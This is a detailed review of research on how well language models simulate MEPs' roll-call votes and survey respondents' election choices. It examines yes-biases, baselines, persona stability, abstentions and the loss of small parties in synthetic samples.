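Votes allow a stricter test of imitation than speeches, because each simulated vote is either right or wrong. Two studies have tested models this way on the European Parliament. Kreutner and colleagues told models to play each MEP and compared the simulated votes with the real ones. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models an MEP's speech and had them predict how the speaker voted. Both studies conclude that models do best on groups in or near the centre, but much of that advantage comes from differences in how often the groups vote FOR.

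### How the simulation worked

Kreutner and colleagues picked 47 roll-call votes from 2024 that each had their own press release and debate, which suggests that the Parliament considered them important. The subjects include artificial intelligence, nature restoration, aid to Ukraine and driving licences. The researchers excluded members who did not vote, because the records don't include a reason, and ended up with 27,770 decisions by 710 members.

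This selection left out the votes on migration and asylum laws, a major subject, because the Parliament debated those laws as a single package. Far-right parties' votes on them are probably among the easiest to predict, so including them might have raised those parties' scores.

The researchers described each proposal to the models using speeches in which a representative of each group explains the group's position, because the legal texts were too long for the models and official summaries mostly praised the proposals. The speeches average nearly 1,500 characters and make up most of the prompt. The researchers translated them with Google Translate, anonymised them and shuffled their order. A model playing a member of ID could therefore read ID's own argument without being told which speech it was.

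The prompt described the member with either the full list of facts, including party and group, or a summary of the member's Wikipedia article. The model then voted FOR, AGAINST or ABSTENTION, and in some runs it wrote an explanation first. Each case was run three times, and the votes agreed 87% of the time.

They tested four models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The first of the 47 votes took place on 16 January 2024, after Llama's training data end, so these models cannot have memorised the results. Alibaba has not disclosed the cut-off for Qwen's training data.

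The larger Llama model did best, with a weighted F1 of 0.793 when it received the list of facts and generated an explanation before voting. Under the same conditions, the larger Qwen model scored 0.789, the smaller Llama 0.728 and the smaller Qwen 0.670, barely above the baseline of 0.666 for always voting FOR.

The smaller Qwen model's results also show that this score can reward a model for voting FOR. With Wikipedia summaries and no explanation, the model voted FOR 95% of the time and scored 0.712. When it had to explain its vote first, it voted FOR 84% of the time, correctly predicted 199 abstentions instead of 19, and became better at predicting votes against, but its score fell to 0.697.

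### Each group's score beside its baseline

The table compares the two larger models' best runs with each group's always-FOR baseline. The share of FOR votes, p, is estimated from the baseline, which equals 2p²/(1 + p).

| Group | Share of FOR votes (estimate) | Always-FOR baseline | Llama 70B | Llama's gain over baseline | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 66% | 0.521 | 0.711 | +0.190 | 0.735 |
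| S&D | 94% | 0.909 | 0.924 | +0.015 | 0.917 |
| Greens/EFA | 84% | 0.768 | 0.867 | +0.099 | 0.842 |
| Renew | 93% | 0.901 | 0.900 | −0.001 | 0.899 |
| EPP | 84% | 0.762 | 0.804 | +0.042 | 0.799 |
| ECR | 45% | 0.283 | 0.592 | +0.309 | 0.574 |
| ID | 30% | 0.135 | 0.529 | +0.394 | 0.574 |

S&D and Renew have the highest raw scores and the two right-wing groups have the lowest, but most of the centre's apparent advantage arises because the model tends to answer FOR and the centre groups usually vote that way. The model scored 0.900 for Renew, while a program that answered FOR every time would score 0.901. The speeches and the facts about each member therefore added nothing to the score for Renew, and they added 0.015 for S&D.

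The larger gain for ID doesn't mean that the model has learned more about ID than about Renew, because always answering FOR is an easy baseline to beat for a group that votes FOR 30% of the time. Always answering AGAINST would be a fairer baseline for the two right-wing groups. Judging by their majority positions, both groups opposed about half of the proposals, so this baseline would score about 0.33. The larger Llama model beats it by about 0.26 for the ECR and 0.20 for ID. These gains are smaller than those in the table but still larger than the gain for any centre group.

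The centre groups also leave less room for improvement. Even a perfect prediction of Renew's votes would gain only 0.099 over the baseline, and the remaining votes are difficult to predict. Kreutner and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes about S&D, Renew and the Greens concern members who broke with their group. For The Left, the ECR and ID, the model often gets the whole group's position wrong. Gains over the baseline therefore aren't a fair way to rank the groups either.

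The researchers also built a simpler predictor by training BERT, a small language model, to judge whether a speech supports a proposal. They then gave every member of a group the vote implied by their representative's speech. This method scored 0.762 overall, and for the EPP it scored 0.823, against 0.804 for the larger Llama model's simulation. When Llama judged the speeches instead, the method scored 0.568 for ID, against 0.529 for the simulation. Both versions of the predictor use information about which group gave each speech, which the simulated members do not have. Some of the simulation's errors about ID may therefore arise because the model fails to match an ID member with ID's speech.

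### Too much support from the ECR, too much opposition from ID

The larger Llama model made different errors for different groups when predicting how their majorities would vote. Most of its errors for the ECR were wrongly predicted yes votes. For example, it predicted that the group would support rules on the energy performance of buildings and limits on fluorinated gases, but the group opposed both. Its errors for The Left were similar. It predicted support for the EU's funding programme for Ukraine and a shared system for health data, both of which the group opposed.

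For ID, the model correctly predicted the group's position on all of the roughly 25 proposals that its majority opposed, but on fewer than half of those it supported. It predicted that ID would oppose rules on ozone-depleting substances and on empowering consumers for the green transition, but ID voted for both. A tendency to answer yes can't explain these errors. The model seems to have overestimated ID's hostility to EU legislation, particularly environmental legislation.

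*Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* reports a similar result for the Swiss Greens, whom the model generally placed further left than their votes did. The Greens had often voted closer to the centre to strengthen alliances with left-leaning centrists. In both cases the model's prediction is closer to the party's reputation than to its voting record.

Abstentions are another problem. ID's majority abstained on about eight of the 47 proposals, and the larger Llama model never predicted abstention as any group's majority position. Suppose ID's votes divide into 30% FOR, 50% AGAINST and 20% ABSTENTION, which is close to the real figures. A model that gets every FOR and AGAINST vote right but predicts AGAINST for every abstention has a precision of 50/70, or 0.71, on AGAINST. Its F1 on that answer is 0.83, and its overall score is

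0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0 ≈ 0.72

More than half of the distance between ID's actual score and a perfect one could thus come from abstentions alone.

The larger Qwen model predicted some abstentions, but only 13% of those predictions were correct, and it identified fewer than 10% of the real ones. Kreutner and colleagues point out that only about 1% of the speeches in the prompts were neutral. They also suggest that abstaining is often tactical and depends on consequences that simulated members don't face. Opposition groups are freer to abstain than members of a coalition, which needs their votes, and a member whose national party and European group disagree may abstain to avoid offending either.

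### Does the model know too little about the members?

If the gaps between groups came from missing knowledge, supplying the facts should close them. To test this, the researchers gave the smaller Llama model a name-only prompt, then added one fact at a time.

| Group | Always-FOR baseline | Name only | Name and European group | Name and national party | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.615 | 0.609 | 0.618 |
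| S&D | 0.909 | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| Renew | 0.901 | 0.883 | 0.896 | 0.867 | 0.888 |
| EPP | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| ECR | 0.283 | 0.382 | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.436 |
| ID | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.302 | 0.441 | 0.411 |

Names alone gave an overall score of 0.681, just above the baseline. Adding the national party raised it to 0.722, almost as high as the 0.728 for all the facts together. Country, birthplace and gender made very little difference, and age slightly lowered the score.

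ID gained most when the national party was named, with its score nearly doubling from 0.222 to 0.441. This suggests that the smaller Llama model either hadn't learned which party most ID members belonged to or didn't use that information. Naming the European group helped much less, possibly because the model's training data contained far more about parties such as Italy's Lega or France's Rassemblement National than about the group they sat in. The result fits research cited by Kreutner and colleagues that finds MEPs answer mainly to their national parties, which control whether they can stand again.

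ID's name-only score is above its baseline, but this isn't evidence that the model knew anything about the members. With the same 30/50/20 division of ID's votes, a program that voted AGAINST at random a tenth of the time and FOR otherwise would score about 0.22. Random votes against would also improve the ECR's score, because its baseline is low.

Recognising more politicians did not make the simulated votes more accurate for the Greens. When given only names, the same model recognised more of them than of any other group, but its simulated votes for them scored 0.746, below their baseline of 0.768. The Greens vote FOR 84% of the time, so identifying someone as a Green helps little unless the model can also predict which proposals the Greens will reject.

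Information in the model also doesn't necessarily affect its votes. Kreutner and colleagues found that adding the full list of facts improved predictions even for members the model had recognised by name. Nourji recovered some information about earlier MEPs' left–right positions from inside the same version of Llama. This also suggests that such a model can hold more information than its votes show when it is given only a name, but Nourji warns that finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it when writing.

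Missing knowledge therefore explains much of the right-wing groups' poor results with name-only prompts. It can't explain the main results in the same way, because those prompts included the party and the group. The model may still have lacked detailed knowledge of what the parties want, and its mistakes about ID seem to be an example.

### A tendency to say yes

Kreutner and colleagues had the models vote on the same 47 proposals without a persona, telling them only "You are a helpful assistant". The larger Llama and the larger Qwen each voted for 43, and the smaller Llama voted for 46. The smaller Qwen voted for 39, voted against three and abstained on five.

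The speeches might have caused this, since about 67% of them supported the proposal. The researchers therefore had the larger Llama model write an opposing version of each speech, using only information from the original. Three volunteers checked one such version for each proposal and agreed that 43 of the 47 had changed sides.

| Model without a persona | FOR votes with the real speeches | FOR votes with the reversed speeches |
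|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 43 of 47 | 32 of 47 |
| Llama 8B | 46 of 47 | 38 of 47 |
| Qwen 72B and Qwen 7B | 43 and 39 of 47 | No change |

If the models had simply followed the majority of speakers, reversing the speeches should have made them oppose most proposals. The Llama models' support fell somewhat, but they still supported 68% and 81% of the proposals, and the Qwen models' support did not change at all. The speeches therefore explain only part of the models' tendency to support proposals.

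Other models behave similarly when the prompt contains no speech. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a small Llama model only the topic of a debate and the member's gender, on a test set with equal numbers of FOR and AGAINST votes. Both predicted FOR almost every time and got about 50% right.

The FOR votes could reflect either a political judgement or a tendency to agree with any proposal. Many of the 47 titles describe aims that few people would oppose, such as combating violence against women or preventing human trafficking, so a model that favours EU regulation and a model that agrees to anything would both vote FOR on most of them. Putting each proposal to the model twice, once as written and once as a motion to reject or repeal the same law, would distinguish these explanations, because a model that agrees to anything would support both versions.

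### The models' own politics

According to Kreutner and colleagues, the votes that models cast without a persona match S&D and Renew most closely for three of the models, and the Greens for the smaller Qwen. They see this as consistent with the left-of-centre leaning that other researchers have found. But this is weak evidence, because any program that almost always answers FOR would match S&D and Renew most closely, whatever its political leaning.

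Better evidence comes from national parliaments. Chen and colleagues found that models given no persona agree most with left-wing and centre-left parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and that several become less willing to support a motion when the prompt attributes it to a right-wing party. A general tendency to say yes would not cause that drop in support. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with votes on Swiss referendums and concludes that political bias depends on the test used.

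If a model's own political leaning affected the personas, its errors about other parties should be skewed towards that leaning. The larger Llama model overestimated the ECR's support for environmental laws, which fits this pattern, but it also overestimated ID's opposition to them, which does not. The model's leaning could therefore help to explain the ECR's score, but on its own it is a poor explanation for ID's.

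### Do the personas hold?

A model playing a nationalist may also drift away from the role. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites experiments by Bandaru and colleagues in which groups of debating models converged on left-leaning positions even when the researchers had given them opposing identities.

Kreutner and colleagues tested for this by also giving the simulated members the reversed speeches. The larger Llama model received all the facts about each member and voted without explaining its votes. Its overall score dropped only from 0.772 to 0.753, so the personas still carried a lot of information. Its excess of FOR votes became a slight excess of AGAINST votes.

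The change was very uneven. The simulated members of S&D, Renew and the Greens voted almost as before, while those of The Left, the ECR and ID moved towards AGAINST. With the smaller Llama model, the votes of the two right-wing groups moved in both directions:

| Group | Changed from AGAINST to FOR (median) | Changed from FOR to AGAINST (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 0% | 6.1% |
| S&D | 0% | 0% |
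| Greens/EFA | 0% | 1.5% |
| Renew | 0% | 2.2% |
| EPP | 0% | 4.8% |
| ECR | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| ID | 14.3% | 14.9% |

The researchers conclude that models struggle to maintain a persona whose politics differ from their own, so new arguments easily change that persona's vote but not the vote of a persona that shares the model's politics.

Another possible explanation is that the model followed the speech from the member's own group, which each prompt included. When the researchers reversed the speeches, ID's speech against a proposal became a speech in favour of it. A model that had identified ID's speech by its style or arguments, and voted accordingly, would then change its vote from AGAINST to FOR. This would faithfully imitate a member who follows the group's spokesperson. It would also explain why, to the researchers' surprise, some votes moved towards FOR even though most of the speeches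 had moved towards opposition.

Similarity to the model's default also doesn't easily explain why the S&D personas' votes were so stable. Without a persona, the larger Llama model withdrew its support from 11 of the 47 proposals when the speeches changed. When it played a member of S&D, its votes hardly changed. The comparison isn't exact, because the model explained its votes in only one of the tests, but it suggests that the persona made the votes more stable than they were by default.

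The results by policy area are also consistent with both explanations. The simulated members of S&D, the Greens and The Left kept supporting proposals on employment and women's rights once most of the speeches opposed them. Members of Renew, the EPP, the ECR and ID changed their votes on these subjects more often, while members of The Left changed theirs more on foreign affairs. The model may be biased towards the left's position on workers' rights, or it may have learned which commitments left-wing parties rarely abandon.

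Weak personas are therefore a plausible cause of some of the errors, but this experiment does not prove it. The researchers ask for more tightly controlled tests, because the generated speeches also differed from the originals in style and length. One such test would reverse every speech except the one from the member's own group. If ID's simulated members still changed their votes, their personas were weak, whereas if they voted as they did with the original speeches, they had been following their own spokesperson.

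A simulated vote can be convincing but wrong. In the vote on nature restoration, the larger Llama model played a member of the Irish party Sinn Féin, which sat with The Left. It wrote that the law was a crucial step for the planet, rejected claims that it would hurt farmers, and voted FOR. The real member voted AGAINST. The model's explanation would suit many members of The Left, but this member disagreed with the group on the law.

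### EuroParlVote

In September 2025, Yang and colleagues released EuroParlVote, a dataset that links about 22,000 debate speeches by MEPs, in 24 languages, to how the speakers voted. The data cover seven years and nearly a thousand topics. The researchers left out abstentions. They gave each model the topic and the member's speech in the original language, and told it to vote as that member would.

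This task differs from the one Kreutner and colleagues set. The speech usually reveals what the member thinks, so the test measures a model's ability to interpret political speech more than its knowledge of politicians. It also covers only members who spoke in the debate.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters. With no information about gender or group, GPT-4o predicted 84.2% of the votes correctly and Llama 67.1%. A program that predicted each group's most common vote in the training data got 65.3%. Another program, which was given the majority vote of the member's group on the same proposal, got 88.3%, about four percentage points more than GPT-4o achieved from the speech alone.

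Yang and colleagues report that the models favour centrist groups and do worse on the far left and far right. All the models predict far-right votes better than far-left ones. GPT-4o got 86% right for ID and 75% for The Left. The researchers suggest that far-right speech may be more uniform or direct, and so easier to predict.

The first conclusion describes GPT-4o's results poorly. GPT-4o did better on ID and the ECR than on the EPP, a centre group. Its two lowest scores were for The Left and the Greens, so it had the most trouble with groups to the left of S&D rather than with groups at both ends of the chamber.

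### Why a balanced test set is still unbalanced

In the training data, 88% of the votes are FOR. Yang and colleagues put 774 votes of each kind in the test set so that a model couldn't do well by always answering FOR. This balances the set as a whole but not the votes within each group.

Harbour and Hill, from the earlier example, have 1,000 speeches each. Harbour's speakers nearly always vote FOR, while Hill's split evenly between FOR and AGAINST. A researcher keeps all 550 votes against and randomly draws 550 of the 1,450 votes in favour.

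| Party | All speeches (FOR / AGAINST) | Balanced set (FOR / AGAINST) | Share of FOR votes in the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 950 / 50 | 360 / 50 | 88% |
| Hill | 500 / 500 | 190 / 500 | 28% |

The balanced set has equal numbers of votes for and against, but it makes Hill look like a party that mostly votes against. A program that always predicts AGAINST for Hill would be right 50% of the time on the full data and 72% on the balanced set.

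The same thing happened to ID, whose members gave 5.6% of the speeches in the training set but 16% of those in the test set. Yang and colleagues do not publish the number of FOR votes for each group, but it can be estimated from the group sizes in the different sets, assuming that the researchers drew at random within each type of vote. The table compares these estimates with the models' accuracy.

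| Group | Share of FOR votes in the balanced sets (estimate) | Accuracy of always giving the group's more common vote | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, told the group | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 30% | 70% | 75.2% | 77.4% | 47.4% |
| S&D | 91% | 91% | 88.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% |
| Greens/EFA | 63% | 63% | 66.2% | 67.6% | 61.4% |
| Renew | 88% | 88% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| EPP | 75% | 75% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% |
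| ECR | 20% | 80% | 83.8% | 86.9% | 53.6% |
| ID | 6% | 94% | 86.1% | 88.6% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o is generally more accurate for groups whose votes are more one-sided, with a correlation of about 0.91 across the seven groups. Almost all of ID's votes in these sets are AGAINST, so a model can do well by treating hostile speeches as opposition. Votes from the Left and the Greens are more mixed, so the model has to distinguish complaints that lead to a vote against from those that don't.

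This probably explains much of the difference between the far right and the far left, regardless of how the far right speaks. Compared with a program that always gives the group's more common vote, GPT-4o is about 5 percentage points better for The Left and 8 points worse for ID. That program has an unfair advantage because it is based on how the votes in the test divide, but the comparison does not support the idea that GPT-4o understands ID especially well.

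The errors that Yang and colleagues examined fit this explanation. GPT-4o often mistook criticism for opposition. For example, it wrongly predicted a vote against from a speaker who called a policy's implementation disappointing and slow but wanted to move forward. The opposite mistake happens when a member finds a law too weak. One speaker argued that the EU's carbon border charge should do more for poor countries and voted against, but Gemini noted the speaker's praise for the member in charge of the law and predicted a vote in favour.

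Llama 3.2 also tends to answer yes. It does well on the three centre groups, which mostly vote FOR, but gets only 54% right for the ECR and 47% for The Left. Its results are much closer than GPT-4o's to those of the simulation by Kreutner and colleagues. A weak model that defaults to yes will look biased towards the centre on almost any set of European Parliament votes.

### Telling the model which group the speaker belongs to

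Yang and colleagues also ran the test with the member's political group in the prompt. They conclude that this helps most for groups at the ends of the spectrum, but the gains were mostly for the right and the Greens. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points for the ECR, 3 for ID and 3 for the Greens. It rose by only about 1 point for The Left and Renew, and did not change for S&D.

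These gains are much smaller than ID's gain from adding the national party in the name-only test. The two studies use different scores, but smaller gains make sense here because a label adds less information when the model already has a member's speech than when it has only a name.

The averages need some caution because the published figures for two of the models are inconsistent. The paper reports overall accuracies of 81% for Claude and 83% for Gemini, but their scores for the seven groups would allow at most about 76% and 78%, even if they predicted every vote by non-attached members correctly. The group scores for Llama and Mistral are consistent with their overall scores, and GPT-4o's are very close. For GPT-4o alone, stating the group raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points for The Left, the ECR and ID, and slightly lowered it for S&D and the EPP.

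When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o speeches translated by Google Translate, its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.4%. Kreutner and colleagues used the same service to translate their speeches, so translation errors may have lowered their models' accuracy. Neither study reports whether translation affected some groups' speeches more than others.

### Newer models

Kreutner and colleagues published their study in March 2026 but used models from 2024, and the newest model in EuroParlVote is from April 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated either test with a model released in 2026. Current models would probably interpret the speeches more accurately and have more information about the parties. It is harder to guess whether they would also predict fewer yes votes, because a model can interpret speeches well and still predict yes too often.

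Recent work has moved towards simulating whole political systems. *PoliticalSim* (2026) models elections, legislative debates and legislators' dealings with civil servants and interest groups, and lets researchers switch individual mechanisms on and off. Party discipline and constituents' interests strongly affected its simulated legislators' behaviour, as political theory predicts. The simulation by Kreutner and colleagues lacks these pressures, and adding them might help it simulate abstentions. However, agreement with theory is a weaker test than agreement with recorded votes.

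Repeating the original simulation would be fairly easy. The personas and code are public, and a full run of the larger Llama model with explanations took about 81 hours on two graphics processors. The 47 proposals would no longer be a fair test, though, because the training data of a model trained since 2024 may include how the members voted. A new study would need to use the current Parliament's groups, including Patriots for Europe, and votes held after the model's training cut-off. It should also report each group's FOR, AGAINST and ABSTENTION votes separately, so that readers can tell an accurate model from one that answers FOR every time.

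## Simulated voters in multi-party elections

Simulations of ordinary voters are harder to check than simulations of MEPs because ballots are secret, so researchers rely on surveys in which people report how they voted. Some hope that language models could replace part of this costly work by answering as the respondents would, producing what they call a synthetic sample. Most tests of the idea have used the United States, where voters usually choose between two parties. In Germany, a model has to choose among six or more.

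### From a survey respondent to a synthetic voter

The German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES) surveys a representative sample of Germans about their background, opinions and vote. For *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) turned the answers of 1,905 people into short descriptions that left out how they had voted in the 2017 federal election. Their example is a 28-year-old woman in western Germany with a degree, a job and a medium household income. She isn't religious, places herself on the centre-left, identifies rather weakly with the Greens, and wants easier immigration and smaller income differences. The prompt ends with a question about whether she voted and for which party. Software found the party's name in the model's reply, and the researchers compared it with the respondent's reported vote.

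The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 in July 2023 and wrote the prompts in German. The model answered five times for each person, with a setting that made its answers vary. Only 46% of the answers matched the reported votes. An ordinary regression using the same facts had an overall score of 0.62, but the researchers had fitted it to those same votes, which gave it an advantage.

Simply predicting that everyone votes for the party they identify with would also have been more accurate than GPT-3.5, even though the descriptions given to the model included that party. Based on the study's figures for how the people who identified with each party voted, this rule gives the right answer for about 55% of respondents, counting everyone without a party as a mistake.

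In the table, the share of each party's voters who identify with it is an estimate from the same data.

| Party | Voters who identify with it (estimate) | GPT-3.5, F1 | Regression, F1 | GPT-3.5's estimate of the party's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 76% | 0.62 | 0.73 | No significant error |
| SPD | 71% | 0.52 | 0.67 | No significant error |
| Greens | 65% | 0.52 | 0.70 | Too high |
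| The Left | 59% | 0.45 | 0.64 | Too high |
| AfD | 41% | 0.33 | 0.58 | Too low |
| FDP | 38% | 0.34 | 0.50 | Too low |

Party attachment explains GPT-3.5's uneven results better than an advantage for centre parties does. The model relied heavily on party attachment, and the parties rank in almost the same order by F1 score as by the share of their voters who identify with them. An advantage for the centre would fit the good results for the CDU/CSU and SPD and the poor ones for the AfD. But the model did about as badly for the FDP, a liberal party counted here as part of the centre, and it overestimated the Greens and the Left, which are not counted as centre parties. Party size can't explain why the model did better for the Left than for the FDP, because the two had almost the same number of voters.

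People who vote for a party they don't identify with are hard to predict. More than a quarter of the FDP's voters identified with the CDU/CSU, and about as many identified with no party. The descriptions included other information that could help predict such votes, but GPT-3.5 used it poorly. Among the real respondents, wanting to limit immigration made a vote for the Greens less likely and a vote for the AfD more likely, but the model reproduced only the effect on the Green vote. It also predicted that women were more likely to vote for the Greens or the Left, which the regression on real votes did not support. In 16 answers, it wrote that people aged 58 to 94 were too old to vote.

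### Forecasting the 2024 European election

In *United in Diversity?* (2024), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, now with Bolei Ma, then tried to forecast the 2024 European Parliament election in all 27 member states. Their prompts described about 26,000 eligible voters from a Eurobarometer survey of May and June 2023. Each prompt listed the competing parties and gave the person's demographics, interest in politics, left–right position and views on the EU, but not their party attachment. The researchers had no record of how these people voted, so they compared the predicted totals with the election results.

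According to von der Heyde's (2025) presentation of the study, GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, when the real average was 49%. It named the right winner in 11 of the 27 countries, and its errors in party vote shares averaged 7 to 15 percentage points. The errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. The model underestimated support for the far right in Germany, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024).

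The predictions were more accurate for Western countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Differences in the amount of training text or in the stability of the countries' party systems could explain this. Prompting in the voters' own language instead of English made the predicted vote shares slightly more accurate for France and Poland, but less accurate for Germany and Sweden.

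Using only demographics, without political attitudes, made the predictions of turnout and vote shares even worse, whatever the language of the prompt. Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns, with an even larger overestimate of turnout. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, could not complete the task and answered, for example, that it was difficult to say with certainty.

This was a hard test because the survey took place a year before the election, so even a perfect imitation of the respondents would have missed any later change of mind. The BSW, one of the German parties listed in the prompt, also did not exist yet when people answered the survey.

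### Base and tuned models

Tuning also seems to affect which parties a model associates with voters. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) compared seven base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions. Its voter descriptions, built from the 2021 GLES survey, included a left–right position but no party attachment.

Ball and colleagues measured the models' internal activity instead of their answers. A model's layers contain stored patterns that each make some words more likely and others less likely. The researchers first trained probes to recognise six German parties from the reasons the parties gave for their positions in the Wahl-O-Mat. They then found the stored patterns that best matched each party's probe, measured how strongly each voter's description activated those patterns, and converted the results into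 vote shares.

These shares leaned clearly towards the AfD in four of the seven base models, the exceptions being Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. The tuned models' shares mostly shifted towards the CDU, and also towards the SPD, the Greens and other parties to the AfD's left. Three of the four base models that leaned towards the AfD are successive versions of Llama 3, so they are not independent evidence. The fourth, the base version of Qwen2.5, matched the real result more closely than any other model, base or tuned.

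The shift is consistent with GPT-3.5's low estimate for the AfD, since GPT-3.5 was also tuned. But the shift was measured in internal activations rather than votes, and the researchers acknowledge that their method depends on how well the probes work. The finding justifies testing whether base models choose the AfD too often when asked to name a party, but it doesn't establish that they do.

Most of the models also barely distinguished between kinds of voter. Ball and colleagues measured this with entropy, rescaled so that an even split among the six parties scores 1. Entropy ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 for real voters grouped by left–right position, but stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 in every group for the tuned Qwen2.5 model. A split of 25%, 20%, 17%, 15%, 13% and 10% would score about 0.98. If a model with such a split always named its most likely party, the other five would get no votes.

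### Why small parties and untypical voters vanish

A model that names one party for each person tends to choose the party most typical of that person's description. For example, 1,000 invented voters might have three profiles and choose among three parties, Harbour, Hill and Meadow. Meadow has the support of 10% of the voters in each profile.

| Profile | Voters | Harbour | Hill | Meadow | Most typical party |
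|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City graduates | 300 | 60% | 30% | 10% | Harbour |
| Suburban workers | 400 | 50% | 40% | 10% | Harbour |
| Rural pensioners | 300 | 25% | 65% | 10% | Hill |
| **Real votes** | **1,000** | **455** | **445** | **100** | |
| **Simulated votes** | **1,000** | **700** | **300** | **0** | |

The model has exact information on how each profile votes, but the synthetic sample omits Meadow's 100 voters and turns a near tie into a landslide for Harbour. It also omits rural pensioners who vote for Harbour. The parties' ideologies play no part in this, but if social democrats or Christian democrats lead among most groups in a country, the sample will look biased towards the centre.

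Scoring the model on individual voters would not reveal the problem. Its answers match the real votes of

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 57.5%

of the people. If it instead drew each answer at random with the right probabilities, it would reproduce the real totals on average, but it would match only about 45% of individual votes. The variable answers in the German study may therefore explain part of GPT-3.5's low match rate. The same mechanism could have inflated turnout in the European study. If everybody has a 60% chance of voting and the model gives the likelier answer for each person, predicted turnout is 100%.

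Real models usually keep some of the variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measures the spread of models' survey answers relative to people's, where 1 means an equal spread. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's. In another comparison, the first round of instruction tuning lowered the spread by 0.63 and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The most accurate model, which the researchers had trained further on survey answers, got 57.9% right but had only half the human spread. This is the same trade-off as in the invented example, because the extra training moved the model towards each profile's most typical answer.

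*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) finds that conventional statistical models lose variety too, so tuning isn't the only cause. This is probably because predictions based on a few facts do best when they stay close to the average. Removing the safety training from two language models made one's answers more varied and the other's less so. Answers to questions closely tied to party loyalty kept nearly normal variety, so simulated votes may lose less of it than simulated personal judgements do.

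The best choice of model may also depend on how much people disagree. According to *SimBench* (2025), base models imitate people more accurately on questions that divide opinion, while tuned models do better where most people agree. An election with six competitive parties divides opinion, which favours base models, unless those models really do lean towards the AfD.

### Newer models and other ways of asking

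The German vote study used a model from the GPT-3.5 generation, the European one used models available in 2024, and Ball and colleagues examined open models from 2023 and 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated any of these studies with a model released in 2026, but related tests suggest that the problems remain. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and still advises using synthetic samples only with great caution. It also found that asking for many respondents' answers in one long prompt worked at least as well as asking for them separately.

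In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave three families of open models the same choices between pairs of policies that 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil had faced. In the main comparisons, the variance of the synthetic participants' preferences was 0.4% to 10.5% of the real participants', though the models could still recover the main political divisions. A synthetic sample can therefore show which camps exist but leave out most of the variety within them.

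Changing how the model answers may help more than changing the model. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which includes GLES data, finds that the match with individual respondents depends strongly on the method used to obtain an answer. One option is to ask for probabilities. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, did this for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with descriptions of 3,880 survey respondents and four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. The descriptions covered demographics, living standard and interest in politics, but not ideology or party attachment. For each person, the model gave a chance of voting and a probability for each party. The person then added to each party's total

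P(voting) × P(party, if voting)

With the right probabilities, this method would give Meadow its 10%. In the Czech test, the best models' estimates of party vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, similar to the error of the last polls before the election. The smallest model gave 61% of respondents no chance of voting, so it did not use the method as intended.

The models may have relied on a memorised result. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the election result directly, with no descriptions of voters, the average error was only 0.5 points. The descriptions did change the answers, especially the details about education and age, and GPT-4o's predictions reproduced the main divide between Czech parties. But a low error on a past election can't show that a model could forecast a new one. The 2024 European study did test a new election, and the models failed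 to predict it, but the researchers asked for a single answer per person rather than probabilities. It is unclear whether asking for probabilities would have made the forecast accurate.

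## How models vote when they speak for no politician

When models are not told whose views to represent, they usually take left-of-centre positions on questionnaires about principles and policy ideas. Their votes on real proposals varied between tests. In a test on Swiss referendums, models sided most often with parties in the middle, but on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments they sided with the left and centre-left.

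### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

The Swiss test comes from *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, by the independent researcher Joel Barmettler. It uses Smartvote, an online questionnaire that lets Swiss voters compare their views with those of candidates. Barmettler put the 75 questions from the 2023 election to 72 models, in German and with arguments for and against each proposal. Barmettler then dropped eight questions about budgets and six models, mostly for refusing too many questions, and compared the remaining models' answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament.

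Each answer has a value: 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. If a is the model's answer and b is a member's, then

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (a − b)² / 100²)

A model that answers "rather yes" scores 93.75 against a member who said "yes", 75 against one who said "rather no", and 43.75 against one who said "no".

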